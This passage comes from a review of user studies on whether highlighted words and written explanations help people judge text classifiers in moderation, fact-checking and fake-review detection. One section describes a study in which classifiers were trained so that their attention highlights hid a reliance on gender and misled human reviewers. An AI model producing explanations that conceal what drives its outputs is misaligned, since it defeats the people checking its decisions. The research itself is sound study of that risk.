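| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 3.70 | 5.17 |
| Understanding of the system (1–7) | 3.28 | 5.33 |

The acceptance rate for wrong topics can be calculated from the other published averages. People accepted more of the correct topics and fewer of the wrong ones, but no change in performance was significant. With 360 decisions in each half, chance alone could shift accuracy by about 7 points either way, so the experiment can't rule out a useful gain. The ratings rose far more clearly than accuracy did, and people felt much surer of their decisions even though more than a third were still wrong.

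Sixteen participants said the highlights had changed how they read. Some began with the highlighted sentences or spent longer on them, and some read nothing else. Eleven thought the highlights helped them finish faster, although participants took 14% longer on average with highlights. They spent part of the extra time working out whether to trust the display and part using it to confirm decisions they had already made.

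Highlights helped some people learn which words indicate a topic. One participant noticed that "plasma" kept appearing in darkly highlighted sentences and took it as a sign of the topic "hematology". But highlights could also lead people to repeat the classifier's mistakes. The classifier counted words without regard to context, so it could highlight a sentence that mentioned a subject only as a suggestion for future research. Some participants saw the right keywords in such a sentence, along with a high confidence score, and accepted the topic.

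Rejecting a topic was harder than accepting one. Participants said they rejected a topic confidently only when they could establish that the article was about something else. In one case, an abstract about COVID-19 and surgery turned out to describe teaching surgeons online. The display highlighted only evidence for the topic, so it gave little help in finding evidence against it. Eighteen participants struggled with abstracts that had a confidence near 50% and few highlights, where they most needed help.

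Qu and colleagues always showed confidence and highlights together, so they couldn't measure their effects separately. The interviews suggest that people used the two differently. Twenty-one people used the confidence score to form a first impression before reading, but only four used the highlights for this. Twenty-five used the highlights to question a prediction, for instance by rejecting it when the darkest sentences made no sense.

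Some people do not use explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) started from the assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, but its data showed that this was wrong.

### Professional moderators and hate speech

Professionals, who may read more carefully than crowd-workers, did not catch more mistakes with highlights either. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule each post supposedly broke, and 800 with labelled highlights. In the post "immigrants are parasites", for example, such highlights mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

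The highlights came from human annotators because the best available model was too unreliable. The researchers then added mistakes. A tenth of the posts were harmless but had highlights that made them look like violations, and another tenth were hateful but had a wrong explanation.

Labelled highlights cut the average time per post, about 18 seconds, by 1.34 seconds (7.4%), while the policy rule made no difference. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on the harmless posts with false highlights. Those posts alone produced about 2,000 judgements per display, so this is fairly strong evidence that false highlights did not mislead experienced moderators much, and that highlights did not help them spot the mistakes. Moderators stressed that they still had to read the whole post for context, which may explain both findings.

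Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, showed 283 online participants 12 tweets that a RoBERTa classifier had labelled as anti-Asian hate. Only six were hateful. Some participants saw LIME highlights, some saw a slightly changed version of each tweet that the classifier would not label as hate, and the rest saw no explanation. People with highlights judged 47.6% of the tweets correctly, which is no better than guessing. The researchers report that they did not do significantly better than people with no explanation. They report an advantage over people who saw the changed tweets, but that group averaged 46.5%, which is too close to 47.6% to produce their test result.

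Highlights did make the work less upsetting. Over the session, negative feelings rose by 1.7 points with highlights and by 3.4 points without an explanation (p = 0.03). Nguyen, Xu and colleagues suggest that readers could look at a few hateful words without taking in the whole message. The reduced distress benefits people who do such work all day, but it may come from the same partial reading that Carton and colleagues blame for missed insults.

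### Disinformation

Highlights can also make people reject an AI's classifications too often. In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), Mohseni, Yang and colleagues asked people to share 12 true stories from a queue in which half the stories were fake. The AI classified 75% of the stories correctly. People who saw its keywords as a heatmap agreed with it 51% of the time, compared with about 70% in the groups that saw other explanations or none.

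The researchers describe this as an appropriate loss of trust, because the heatmaps revealed that the AI relied on keywords. But people in every group already underrated the AI. Those with heatmaps thought it was right 46% of the time, compared with 53% for those with no explanation. If people had chosen at random when to agree with the AI, the drop in agreement from 70% to 51% would have lowered their accuracy by more than 9 points. Mohseni and colleagues did not measure how well people chose stories with heatmaps alone. With all the explanations together, 75% of the stories people shared were true, compared with 68% without any AI, but this was not significantly better than with only the AI's prediction and confidence.

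*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared highlights with written explanations. In the study, 406 crowd-workers and 27 journalists judged eight news items, two of which the AI had mislabelled. One group saw only the AI's rating. A second saw the rating, a readability score, and highlights that the researchers had chosen by hand to mark evidence and emotional language. A third saw the rating with a short written explanation.

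Across the three groups, the AI raised crowd-workers' accuracy from 73% to 82%, while journalists' accuracy stayed at 88% to 89%. Journalists did significantly better than crowd-workers when both had highlights, but not when both had written explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought lay people close to expert level, but only ten journalists received them, so the study could have missed a sizeable gap. Both kinds of explanation raised crowd-workers' trust, and Schmitt and colleagues warn that written explanations also led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

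### Written explanations of implied bias

Some offensive posts contain no offensive words. In one example, a woman asks to carry something and is told that one of the boys should do it because it is too heavy for her. Highlighting "too heavy for you" wouldn't state the implication that women are weak. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested explanations that name the group a post targets and the stereotype it implies or, for harmless posts, explain why they only seem offensive.

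In the study, 454 Mechanical Turk workers judged 30 posts on a four-step scale from "allow" to "block". Ten posts were easy. A classifier had got the other 20 wrong, and the researchers agreed that these were hard. Half of the hard posts were subtly toxic, and half looked toxic but were harmless. The explanations came either from the researchers or from GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model from OpenAI.

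| Explanation | All posts | Subtly toxic | Seemingly toxic | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% |
| Targeted group only | 61.7% | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% |
| Written by the researchers | 66.5% | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% |

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by more than 7 points on both kinds of hard post, a larger gain than any highlight produced on toxic comments. The explanations also raised the median time per post from under 11 seconds to about 15.

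The researchers' explanations contained no mistakes, so this result doesn't show that written explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes. The explanations also revealed the right answer, since one that names a stereotype implies that the post is toxic. No group saw the correct label alone or with highlights, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the answer rather than the reasoning. Still, people often didn't accept the answer. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the scale to toxic or harmless, people with a correct explanation were right on only 64% of the subtly toxic posts.

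GPT-3.5's explanations are a better test of what happens when the AI is wrong, because only 60% of them were correct on the subtly toxic posts. One post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website. GPT-3.5's explanation left out the insinuation of incest and described the post as a joke about unrelated websites. Readers' accuracy on that post was 55% without an explanation, 40% with GPT-3.5's and 60% with the researchers'. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4 already reached 80% on the subtly toxic posts in 2023, but this doesn't help readers recognise the bad explanations that remain.

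*AI Knows Best?* (2025) suggests that written reasoning is riskier than highlights when the AI is wrong. It varied the two separately in a task about tutoring decisions. Participants who saw only the AI's label were wrong on around 70% of the questions the AI got wrong. Written reasoning significantly increased such errors (p = 0.004), while highlights had no significant effect (p = 0.48).

The content of an explanation may matter more than its form. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, tested explanations that picked out parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict. People who read these explanations accepted wrong advice no more often than people who saw no explanation. The researchers think the focus on evidence may have made flaws in the argument easier to notice, but they warn that evidence quoted out of context could be very persuasive.

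In some classification tasks, highlights could mark claims that readers can check. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a phishing detector that highlights who the sender of an email claims to be and what action the sender requests. A reader can compare the claimed identity with the sender's address, but can't look up whether the word "Chicago" indicates a fake review. The detector's user study had ten people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a large benefit.

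### Are error-heavy samples realistic?

One objection to the experiment is that nobody would use a classifier that is wrong on most of the comments people see. Carton and colleagues concede that their sample probably made participants more sceptical of the model and changed how they reacted to toxicity. For about 90% of comments in the full dataset, fewer than half of the raters had judged the comment toxic, compared with half of the comments in the experiment. With a better model, people might have paid more attention to the highlights and learned more from them.

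The objection casts some doubt on the exact numbers but less on the overall finding, because experiments with more accurate AI also failed to show that highlights help people catch mistakes. Calabrese and colleagues simulated a model that was right on 90% of posts, and Mohseni and colleagues used one that was right on 75% of stories. A more reliable model could even worsen the problem of unmarked text, since readers would have better reason to assume that text without highlights is harmless.

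The texts that reach human reviewers are also harder than average. Calabrese and colleagues explain that platforms immediately remove posts their systems flag with high confidence, and that people handle the remaining violations, user reports and appeals. *HateBuffer* (2025) reports that YouTube and Spotify similarly leave ambiguous comments to human moderators. If the AI decides the easy cases, its accuracy on all texts is a poor guide to its accuracy on the texts people review.

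*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study from 2026, shows how far the two can differ.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the model was wrong on 76 of the 122 items (62%) where it had low confidence, almost the same error rate as in Carton and colleagues' sample. Showing people the model's outputs raised their accuracy on the items the model got right but did not meaningfully help on the items it got wrong. The study did not test highlights, but it confirms that selecting low-confidence cases, a realistic way to choose what people review, can produce a sample in which the model is mostly wrong.

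Even the posts with the highest scores include many false alarms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores in each language and country. On average across languages, 38% of them were offensive but did not target a protected group. Highlights should help most with these false alarms, because the reader can see which swear word raised the score. Carton and colleagues' participants wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts when they saw highlights, but Snapchat's moderators were no more accurate on such posts with highlights than without.

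## Whether highlights should be faithful to the model or plausible to the reader

A moderator who overrules a classifier because it highlighted a harmless swear word assumes that the word caused the prediction. That assumption can be false because highlighting methods only approximate what a classifier does, and some highlights look sensible without describing the classifier at all.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They complain that researchers often confuse the two or don't state which they are measuring.

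A highlight can be faithful to the model without being plausible to the reader, and vice versa. The word "my" adds 0.6 to the score of the invented hotel review, so a highlight on it is faithful, but most readers will not see why "my" would suggest a fake. Suppose the review also contains "amazing", which the classifier gives a weight of zero. Readers who associate gushing praise with fake reviews would find a highlight on "amazing" convincing, even though the word had no effect on the prediction.

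### Testing faithfulness by deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two tests of faithfulness that need no human judge. Both start from the probability that the model gives its predicted label when it has the full text:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in that probability when the highlighted words are gone. A high value means that the highlighted words mattered. A negative value means that the model became more confident without them.
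- Sufficiency is the fall in that probability when only the highlighted words remain. A low value means that the highlighted words are enough to produce the prediction, so lower is better.

The classifier gives the invented review a 77% probability of being deceptive. If the display highlights "Chicago" and "my", removing them leaves "luxury" and "bathroom", with a score of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and a probability of 43%. Keeping only "Chicago" and "my" gives a score of 1.5 and a probability of 82%. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.34 and sufficiency is −0.05. Sufficiency is negative because keeping only the highlighted words also removes "bathroom", the only evidence against the label.

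Other highlights on the same review would score differently (the last two columns use unrounded probabilities):

| Highlighted | Probability without these words | Probability with only these words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago", "my" | 43% | 82% | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| "Chicago", "bathroom" | 75% | 52% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| "amazing" | 77% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The tests correctly show that "amazing" is irrelevant. But they also give a poor score to "Chicago" and "bathroom", which an unsigned display would highlight because they have the largest weights. Those highlights faithfully show which words mattered most. They score badly because the two weights have opposite signs and nearly cancel out. The tests give high scores to words that support the predicted label, so a display that also shows evidence against the label will look unfaithful.

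Deletion tests have further problems with neural networks. If a product review contains both "terrible" and "awful", removing either word may barely change the model's output because the other is enough, so each will seem unimportant. The tests assume that each part of the text contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg point out but don't endorse. Cutting out key words also makes a text unlike those the model trained on, so the probability may fall because the text is odd. Some researchers retrain the model on the shortened texts to avoid this, but DeYoung and colleagues kept the original model.

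The number of highlighted words matters too, since removing half of a text usually changes the prediction, whichever half is removed. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average the results over several highlight lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and compare them with the results for randomly chosen words. They describe the best way to measure faithfulness as an open question.

### People's own reasons as a standard

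The same researchers assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that supported the correct label. Comparing a model's highlights with these human rationales is a way to measure plausibility. This method assumes that people broadly agree on the reasons for a label, and they mostly do. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotators scored 0.71 for movie reviews and between 0.62 and 0.85 across the six datasets for which a figure is available.

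The most plausible highlights were often not the most faithful. These are the results for one BERT-based classifier of movie reviews, where "gradients" scores each word by how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in it:

| Method | Match with human rationales (up to 1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
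| LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Random scores | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

Attention matched the human rationales better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. A designer who chose the method that better matched human rationales would often pick the one that is less faithful to the model.

Human rationales are an especially awkward standard for decision aids, because people mark reasons for the correct label and not for the classifier's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones, so they would keep human rationales out of any test of faithfulness. Highlights tuned to look like human reasoning may also make a wrong label as persuasive as a right one. When Bansal and colleagues had a researcher choose convincing phrases for both labels, people liked the highlights more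 but did not decide more accurately.

A designer can instead train the model to rely on words that people would choose. DeYoung and colleagues trained rationale extractors like the one by Lei and colleagues, both with and without human rationales as examples. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the examples raised the overlap with human choices from 0.38 to 0.69 out of 1 and slightly improved the model's predictions. The predictor still received only the extracted words, so the rationales became more plausible without weakening the design's guarantee. On movie reviews, however, the word-by-word overlap fell from 0.32 to 0.29. DeYoung and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people preferred rationales from a model trained this way, but that preference doesn't show that anyone made better decisions.

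Language models can now choose highlights more as people do without such training. In Highlighted Chain of Thought, a 2025 method, the model writes the marks itself, but the marked facts may not have produced its answer. Students who saw the marks accepted more of the wrong answers, which is the danger that worries supporters of faithfulness.

### Highlights that hide what the model uses

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge assumes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. If it doesn't, the judge trusts the prediction more than is justified, with legal consequences. They think this may be the worst possible case, since an implausible explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

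*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can produce such explanations deliberately. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from short biographies whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make the models more likely to rely on gender. One model was right 96.4% of the time with words such as "Ms." and "he", and 93.3% without them.

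They then trained the model again with a penalty for attention on gender words:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − g)

Here g is the share of attention on gender words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a share of 50% and 0.001 for a share of 0.1%. Even with λ at 0.1, the share fell from about 50% to less than 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The network could still use gender because it mixes information between neighbouring words before it computes attention. On a similar task, the researchers set all attention on the gender words to zero after training, and the model still got more than 99% of cases right.

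Three graduate students looked at 50 predictions with each of three kinds of attention highlights. For each prediction, they said whether they thought gender had influenced it. After each set of 50, they rated how well the highlights captured the factors behind the predictions, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (significantly).

| Highlights | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Rating of the highlights |
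|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Attention trained to avoid gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Attention trained to differ from the original as much as possible | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models relied on gender. The second kind of highlight fell on words such as "medicine", and the students trusted it nearly as much as the original. The third kind usually put almost all its colour on one uninformative word, and they distrusted it.

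The sample of three people was very small, and their task was close to checking whether a gender word was coloured. They also judged the model and didn't have to decide anyone's occupation themselves. Still, the result undermines a common use of highlights. At least when highlights come from attention, a reader can't conclude that the model ignored an unmarked word.

### Useful highlights that describe nothing

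Fok and Weld argue that an accurate account of the model matters little for a single decision, which is a reason not to insist on faithful highlights. An account that the reader can't interpret doesn't help.

Jacovi and Goldberg give an example that supports plausible highlights, although they mean it as a warning. They imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the model works, but readers find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more of the right predictions and reject more of the wrong ones. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better decisions do not prove that highlights are faithful. The example also implies that highlights used as a decision aid need to look more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong.

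A hypothetical example shows how much that difference matters. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, and a reader accepts its label when the highlights look sensible and chooses the other label when they don't.

- If the highlights look sensible for 90% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, the reader's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84%.
- If a designer polishes the highlights until they always look sensible, the reader accepts every label and scores 80%.
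- If the highlights are so obscure that they look sensible for only 50% of the right predictions and 40% of the wrong ones, accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 52%.

Faithful highlights can help readers tell a model's mistakes from its correct predictions when the mistakes rest on words that are clearly poor evidence, as when a newsgroup classifier relies on the word "Posting". They help much less when correct predictions also rest on odd-looking words. In fake review detection, for example, "my" looks equally unconvincing whether the classifier is right or wrong.

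### Belief bias

Plausibility depends on what readers already believe. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) examined how this bias affects tests of highlights. In the study, 123 crowd-workers predicted which phrase a reading-comprehension model would pick as its answer. One model was good, so people could often predict its choice by finding the right answer themselves. The other used a crude rule, picking the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Some workers saw the ten words with the highest scores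 from plain gradients or from integrated gradients, one of the methods that Pafla and colleagues tested.

| | Good model | Silly model |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% |

The figures are the shares of the model's answers that people predicted correctly. Without highlights, people facing the silly model gave the true answer 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. Highlights helped them set their own beliefs aside. But the method that did better on the good model did worse than the other on the silly model, where knowing the right answer didn't help people predict the model's answer.

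In a second experiment, 48 people used two models' highlights to choose the better model. When the good model was paired with the silly one, people chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that could be chance. When it was paired with a mediocre model that also behaved fairly sensibly, they chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, about what guessing would give. In half of the comments on integrated gradients, people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues note that those highlights may still have been the more faithful ones, and that an engineer might have made better use of them.

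These experiments measured how well people understood models, and participants did not have to decide whether to accept an answer. They matter for decision aids because most tests use a good model on familiar material, where highlights that agree with common sense will do well. A method that does best in such tests may be the wrong one for cases where the classifier is mistaken.

### How readers misread the colours

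Readers can also misinterpret a faithful highlight. If a display shades "Chicago" darker than "my", its designers assume that people will take "Chicago" to be more important, and by about the right amount. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* by asking people to rate from 1 to 7 how important they thought a given word was to the model.

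In the first study, 50 crowd-workers each rated one word in each of 150 sentences from English reviews. The shades were random because the researchers wanted to know whether people read shades correctly, regardless of how they were produced. The second study used German sentences and 25 people, and the model's supposed task was fact-checking. The third used English reviews again, with 60 people and shades computed with integrated gradients.

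The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did understand the display. But other things distorted their reading:

- Word length had an effect in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell, probably in part because a longer word covers more of the screen with colour.
- Ratings drifted upwards as the first two studies went on, and words in longer sentences received lower ratings.
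- In the first study, strongly positive or negative words seemed more important than their shade warranted.
- A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German study, as did capital letters and grammatical role.

In the invented hotel review, "bathroom" has eight letters, the length at which ratings peaked, while "my" has two. A reader would tend to overrate "bathroom" and underrate "my", even if the shades were exactly right.

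The effect of positive and negative words suggests that people were partly judging what would matter to them, rather than answering the question they were asked. Some said so in their comments. One participant gave a coloured full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. This is belief bias at the level of a single word, and it means that readers adjust faithful highlights towards what they find plausible.

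Replacing the colours with small bars of different heights removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades to compensate for predicted misreading removed the upward drift but introduced a new distortion by word length. Neither change fixed most of the other effects. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the test on Wikipedia sentences with a different attribution method and again found effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and the order in which people saw the sentences.

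Schuff and colleagues found that people misread the strength of highlights, but they collected only ratings of importance. A misreading may be too small to change a decision, particularly when a display marks ten words at once.

### The same advice with different words marked

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) examines how highlights affect people's decisions. In the study, 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for accuracy. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, but a third saw no highlights, a third saw highlights on job-related words such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlights on gendered words such as "she" and "husband".

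The researchers trained two simple linear models, one restricted to job-related words and the other to words that predict gender, and chose biographies on which the two models agreed. LIME then produced signed highlights for each model. Both sets of highlights were faithful to their models, but one looked much more reasonable than the other.

The AI classified 8 of the 14 biographies correctly. All six mistakes followed a stereotype. The AI labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

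Neither highlighting gendered words nor highlighting job-related words made people more accurate than showing no highlights, or better at rejecting wrong recommendations while keeping right ones. But people who saw gendered words rejected more of the AI's stereotyped recommendations, and people who saw job-related words accepted more of them, whether or not the recommendations were right. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, that the overall rejection rate was 4.5 percentage points higher with gendered words than with job-related words.

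Participants' decisions could become fairer without becoming more accurate because of how the mistakes were distributed. Schoeffer and colleagues measured fairness by the gap between men's and women's error rates. In their sample, 12 of the 14 recommendations followed the stereotype, and six of those 12 were right. Someone who accepted every recommendation would wrongly label three of the four male teachers as professors and none of the female teachers, a gap of 75 points. If they instead rejected a random fifth of the stereotyped recommendations, they would on average mislabel 60% of the male teachers and 20% of the female teachers, which would shrink the gap to 40 points. They would still average 8 right out of 14, because they would lose as many correct answers as they gained.

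Participants who saw highlights also rated the AI's fairness after they had finished. They gave lower ratings when the highlighted words were gendered. Those who gave low ratings had overruled the AI more often, but they had not been better at choosing when to overrule it.

Both sides of the argument can cite this experiment. The gendered highlights showed something true about the model that an organisation choosing a model would want to know. But a person deciding about one biography can't infer from a highlighted "she" that the recommendation is wrong. The job-related highlights were equally true, and they made recommendations with the same bias more credible. A model can be biased without using any gendered words, so highlights that look fair are weak evidence of fair decisions.

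Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations need to do more than reveal whether a model uses sensitive information. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) moves in that direction by testing explanations about fairness itself in parole decisions, and finds that they improve fairness. Those explanations help in a different way from highlighted words.

### Explaining words that seem to point the wrong way

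Highlights on fake reviews are still hard to interpret, even with newer classifiers. In *Do the Explanations Make Sense?* (2025), Shajalal, Atabuzzaman and colleagues asked 12 master's students to rate three reviews from one star (fake) to five (genuine), then to rate them again after seeing highlights. All three reviews were fake, which the students did not know. They changed 12 of their 36 ratings, five towards "fake" and seven towards "genuine", so overall the highlights did not help them judge the reviews more accurately.

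Several students said single words were the wrong kind of reason, because they had judged the reviews by structure, length and tone. One rated the highlights two out of ten as an explanation. Another lowered their rating of a review from five stars to two after seeing "excellent", "amazing" and "great" highlighted, which matched the student's own idea of a fake review. The study had no comparison group and used only three reviews, so it can only illustrate the problem.

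One remedy is to keep the faithful highlight and explain it. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) tried this in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. They trained classifiers on Amazon reviews and looked for words that predicted the opposite of what people would expect. "Problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" predicts a negative review of a car part because people usually mention fit only when the part didn't fit. These patterns are reliable, and the classifiers predicted significantly worse without the words.

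To find such words, the researchers used a language model, BART, to predict the sentiment each word conveyed and compared its predictions with the classifier's. BART's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the participants' answers over 600 words. A designer could use a similar check to identify highlights that will puzzle readers.

In the main part of the experiment, 300 people each judged whether four puzzling words predicted positive or negative reviews. For each word, they also listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way and said whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. Each person worked with one of six displays: no help, a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, a set of example reviews, a list of typical phrases, or the pie chart combined with either the examples or the phrases.

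Without help, people chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Only 25% of the time did they choose correctly and also accept the word as evidence. The pie chart significantly improved both rates, but it did not help people list valid situations, and they found it no more understandable or trustworthy than no help. The typical phrases helped people choose the right sentiment and think of valid situations. Example reviews alone took longer to use and did not significantly improve the choice of sentiment. The combinations worked best overall, and people rated them more helpful, but no display made people more confident in their answers.

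Qu and colleagues warn that the pie chart on its own can lead people to accept a pattern without understanding it. The reader is still being persuaded, first to accept the word because of a statistic, and then to accept the label because of the word.

The typical phrases are more promising because they give readers something to compare with the text. A reader who knows that the classifier counts "problems" as positive because of phrases like "no more problems" can check the words around the highlight. If the review says "problems with the battery", the usual reason does not apply and the classifier may be wrong. Qu and colleagues did not test this, since their participants judged single words and never had to accept or reject a whole review's label.

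## How tutorials and knowledge of the task change the effect

Highlights may have helped so little because participants had never learned how to interpret them. In most experiments, people first saw highlighted words like "Chicago" while already making decisions. Lai and colleagues proposed teaching people the classifier's patterns beforehand, and their three experiments on fake hotel reviews are the main evidence on whether this works.

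### Tutorials before the task

Experiment 1 measured what a tutorial achieves on its own. The 480 participants, 80 in each of six groups, judged 20 reviews without highlights, a label or any other help. One group had no training. The others received one of these tutorials:

- six written guidelines from earlier research, such as that fake reviews contain more superlatives;
- ten training reviews chosen at random;
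- ten training reviews chosen by SP-LIME, a method that tries to cover as many important words as possible;
- ten training reviews chosen by spaced repetition, which brings important words back after a gap;
- the guidelines together with the ten spaced reviews.

For each training review, participants guessed whether it was genuine and then saw the correct answer, the model's prediction, and red and green highlights.

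SP-LIME and spaced repetition measure a word's importance in the same way. Both take the square root of the sum of the word's absolute weights across all the training reviews in which it is among the ten most heavily weighted words. Common words with large weights therefore count most. SP-LIME searches for the ten reviews whose highlighted words have the greatest total importance, counting each word once. Spaced repetition counts a word only if its first and last appearances are at least three places apart. For example, "Chicago" counts if it is highlighted in the second and fifth reviews, but not if it is highlighted only in the second and third. The idea comes from education research on how spacing helps people remember what they have learned.

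People were right about 60% of the time after each kind of tutorial. Every tutorial group did better than the group with no training, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines (p = 0.02) and the random examples (p = 0.007). No tutorial did significantly better than another, so the experiment gives no reason to choose examples by spaced repetition. The differences between the six groups explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

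Participants were poor judges of which tutorials helped. Of those who had a tutorial, 74% called it useful. This rose to 90% for the guidelines with spaced reviews, whose benefit was not significant (p = 0.10). Random examples were significantly less popular than the guidelines, although they seem to have produced the largest gain, judging by the p-values.

Lai and colleagues' interviews with students suggest why the gains were small. One student summed up the lesson as "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive", but could find no "rhyme or reason" for it. Another worked out, without the guidelines, that fake reviews lack specific details. A third decided that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines, a rule that appears nowhere in the guidelines. After the same kind of tutorial, people can come away having learned a real pattern, memorised a list or invented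 a rule, and they can't easily tell which.

The tutorials also gave no practice in spotting the model's mistakes, because the model happened to be right about every training review the researchers chose. Lai and colleagues concede that their tutorials did not lead people to trust the model the right amount, and they recommend teaching a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### Why a less accurate model gave better highlights

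Highlights shown during the task spare people from remembering everything. In Experiment 2, where everyone had a tutorial, signed highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to 70%. Experiment 3 tested whether training was necessary and whether highlights from a neural network worked as well. Another 480 people judged reviews with one of three kinds of highlights: the linear classifier's weights, LIME scores for BERT, or BERT's attention weights. Half of each group first trained on ten reviews chosen by spaced repetition. Nobody saw a predicted label during the test.

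Training improved accuracy with all three kinds of highlights. People did best with the linear model's highlights, worse with LIME and worst with attention, even though BERT was more accurate than the linear model (90.9% against 86.3%). All these differences were significant (p < 0.001). The kind of highlight explained about 13% of the variation in people's accuracy and training about 5%, so a designer might gain more from changing the highlights than from adding training. Even after training, people reached only about 70% accuracy.

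Lai and colleagues conclude that simple models are more useful for explaining a task to people. A linear model gives a word the same weight in every review, so what a reader learns from one review applies to the next. BERT's highlights are less consistent.

The colours could also explain the ranking. Readers can usually tell the linear model's label by comparing the number of red and green words. LIME's colours may reveal BERT's label less reliably, and attention highlights don't show which label a word supports. Comparing the colour counts with each model's predictions would show how much of the ranking this explains.

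Some of the benefit of training may likewise have come from learning to trust the colours, since the model was right every time in the tutorials. But training also helped people who saw attention highlights, which had no red and green to compare. These people must have learned something else, perhaps the same small amount that people learned in Experiment 1.

### Explaining how patterns combine

*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* tested whether richer explanations make better lessons. Its classifier uses patterns as well as single words. In a restaurant review that says nothing is better than the hot sausages, "better" counts as positive, but the pattern "nothing" followed by a positive word counts as negative. A plain list of patterns does not show this conflict. The argument-based method treats each pattern as an argument that can support or attack others, and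 adjusts its strength based on these relations.

Each of four groups saw a different kind of explanation in the tutorial and again beside the hotel reviews in the final round. These are their average scores out of ten:

| Explanation | Before tutorial | After tutorial | With explanations | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from a linear model | 5.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| List of patterns | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
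| Main arguments | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Arguments that users could expand | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The tutorial alone produced no significant gain in any group, but the explanations helped in all four. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, though with 25 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a gap of half a point. On clothing reviews, the argument-based scores had matched people's own judgements better than the plain list. The researchers suggest that this advantage may not matter for fake reviews, because people can apply a pattern without knowing the reason for it.

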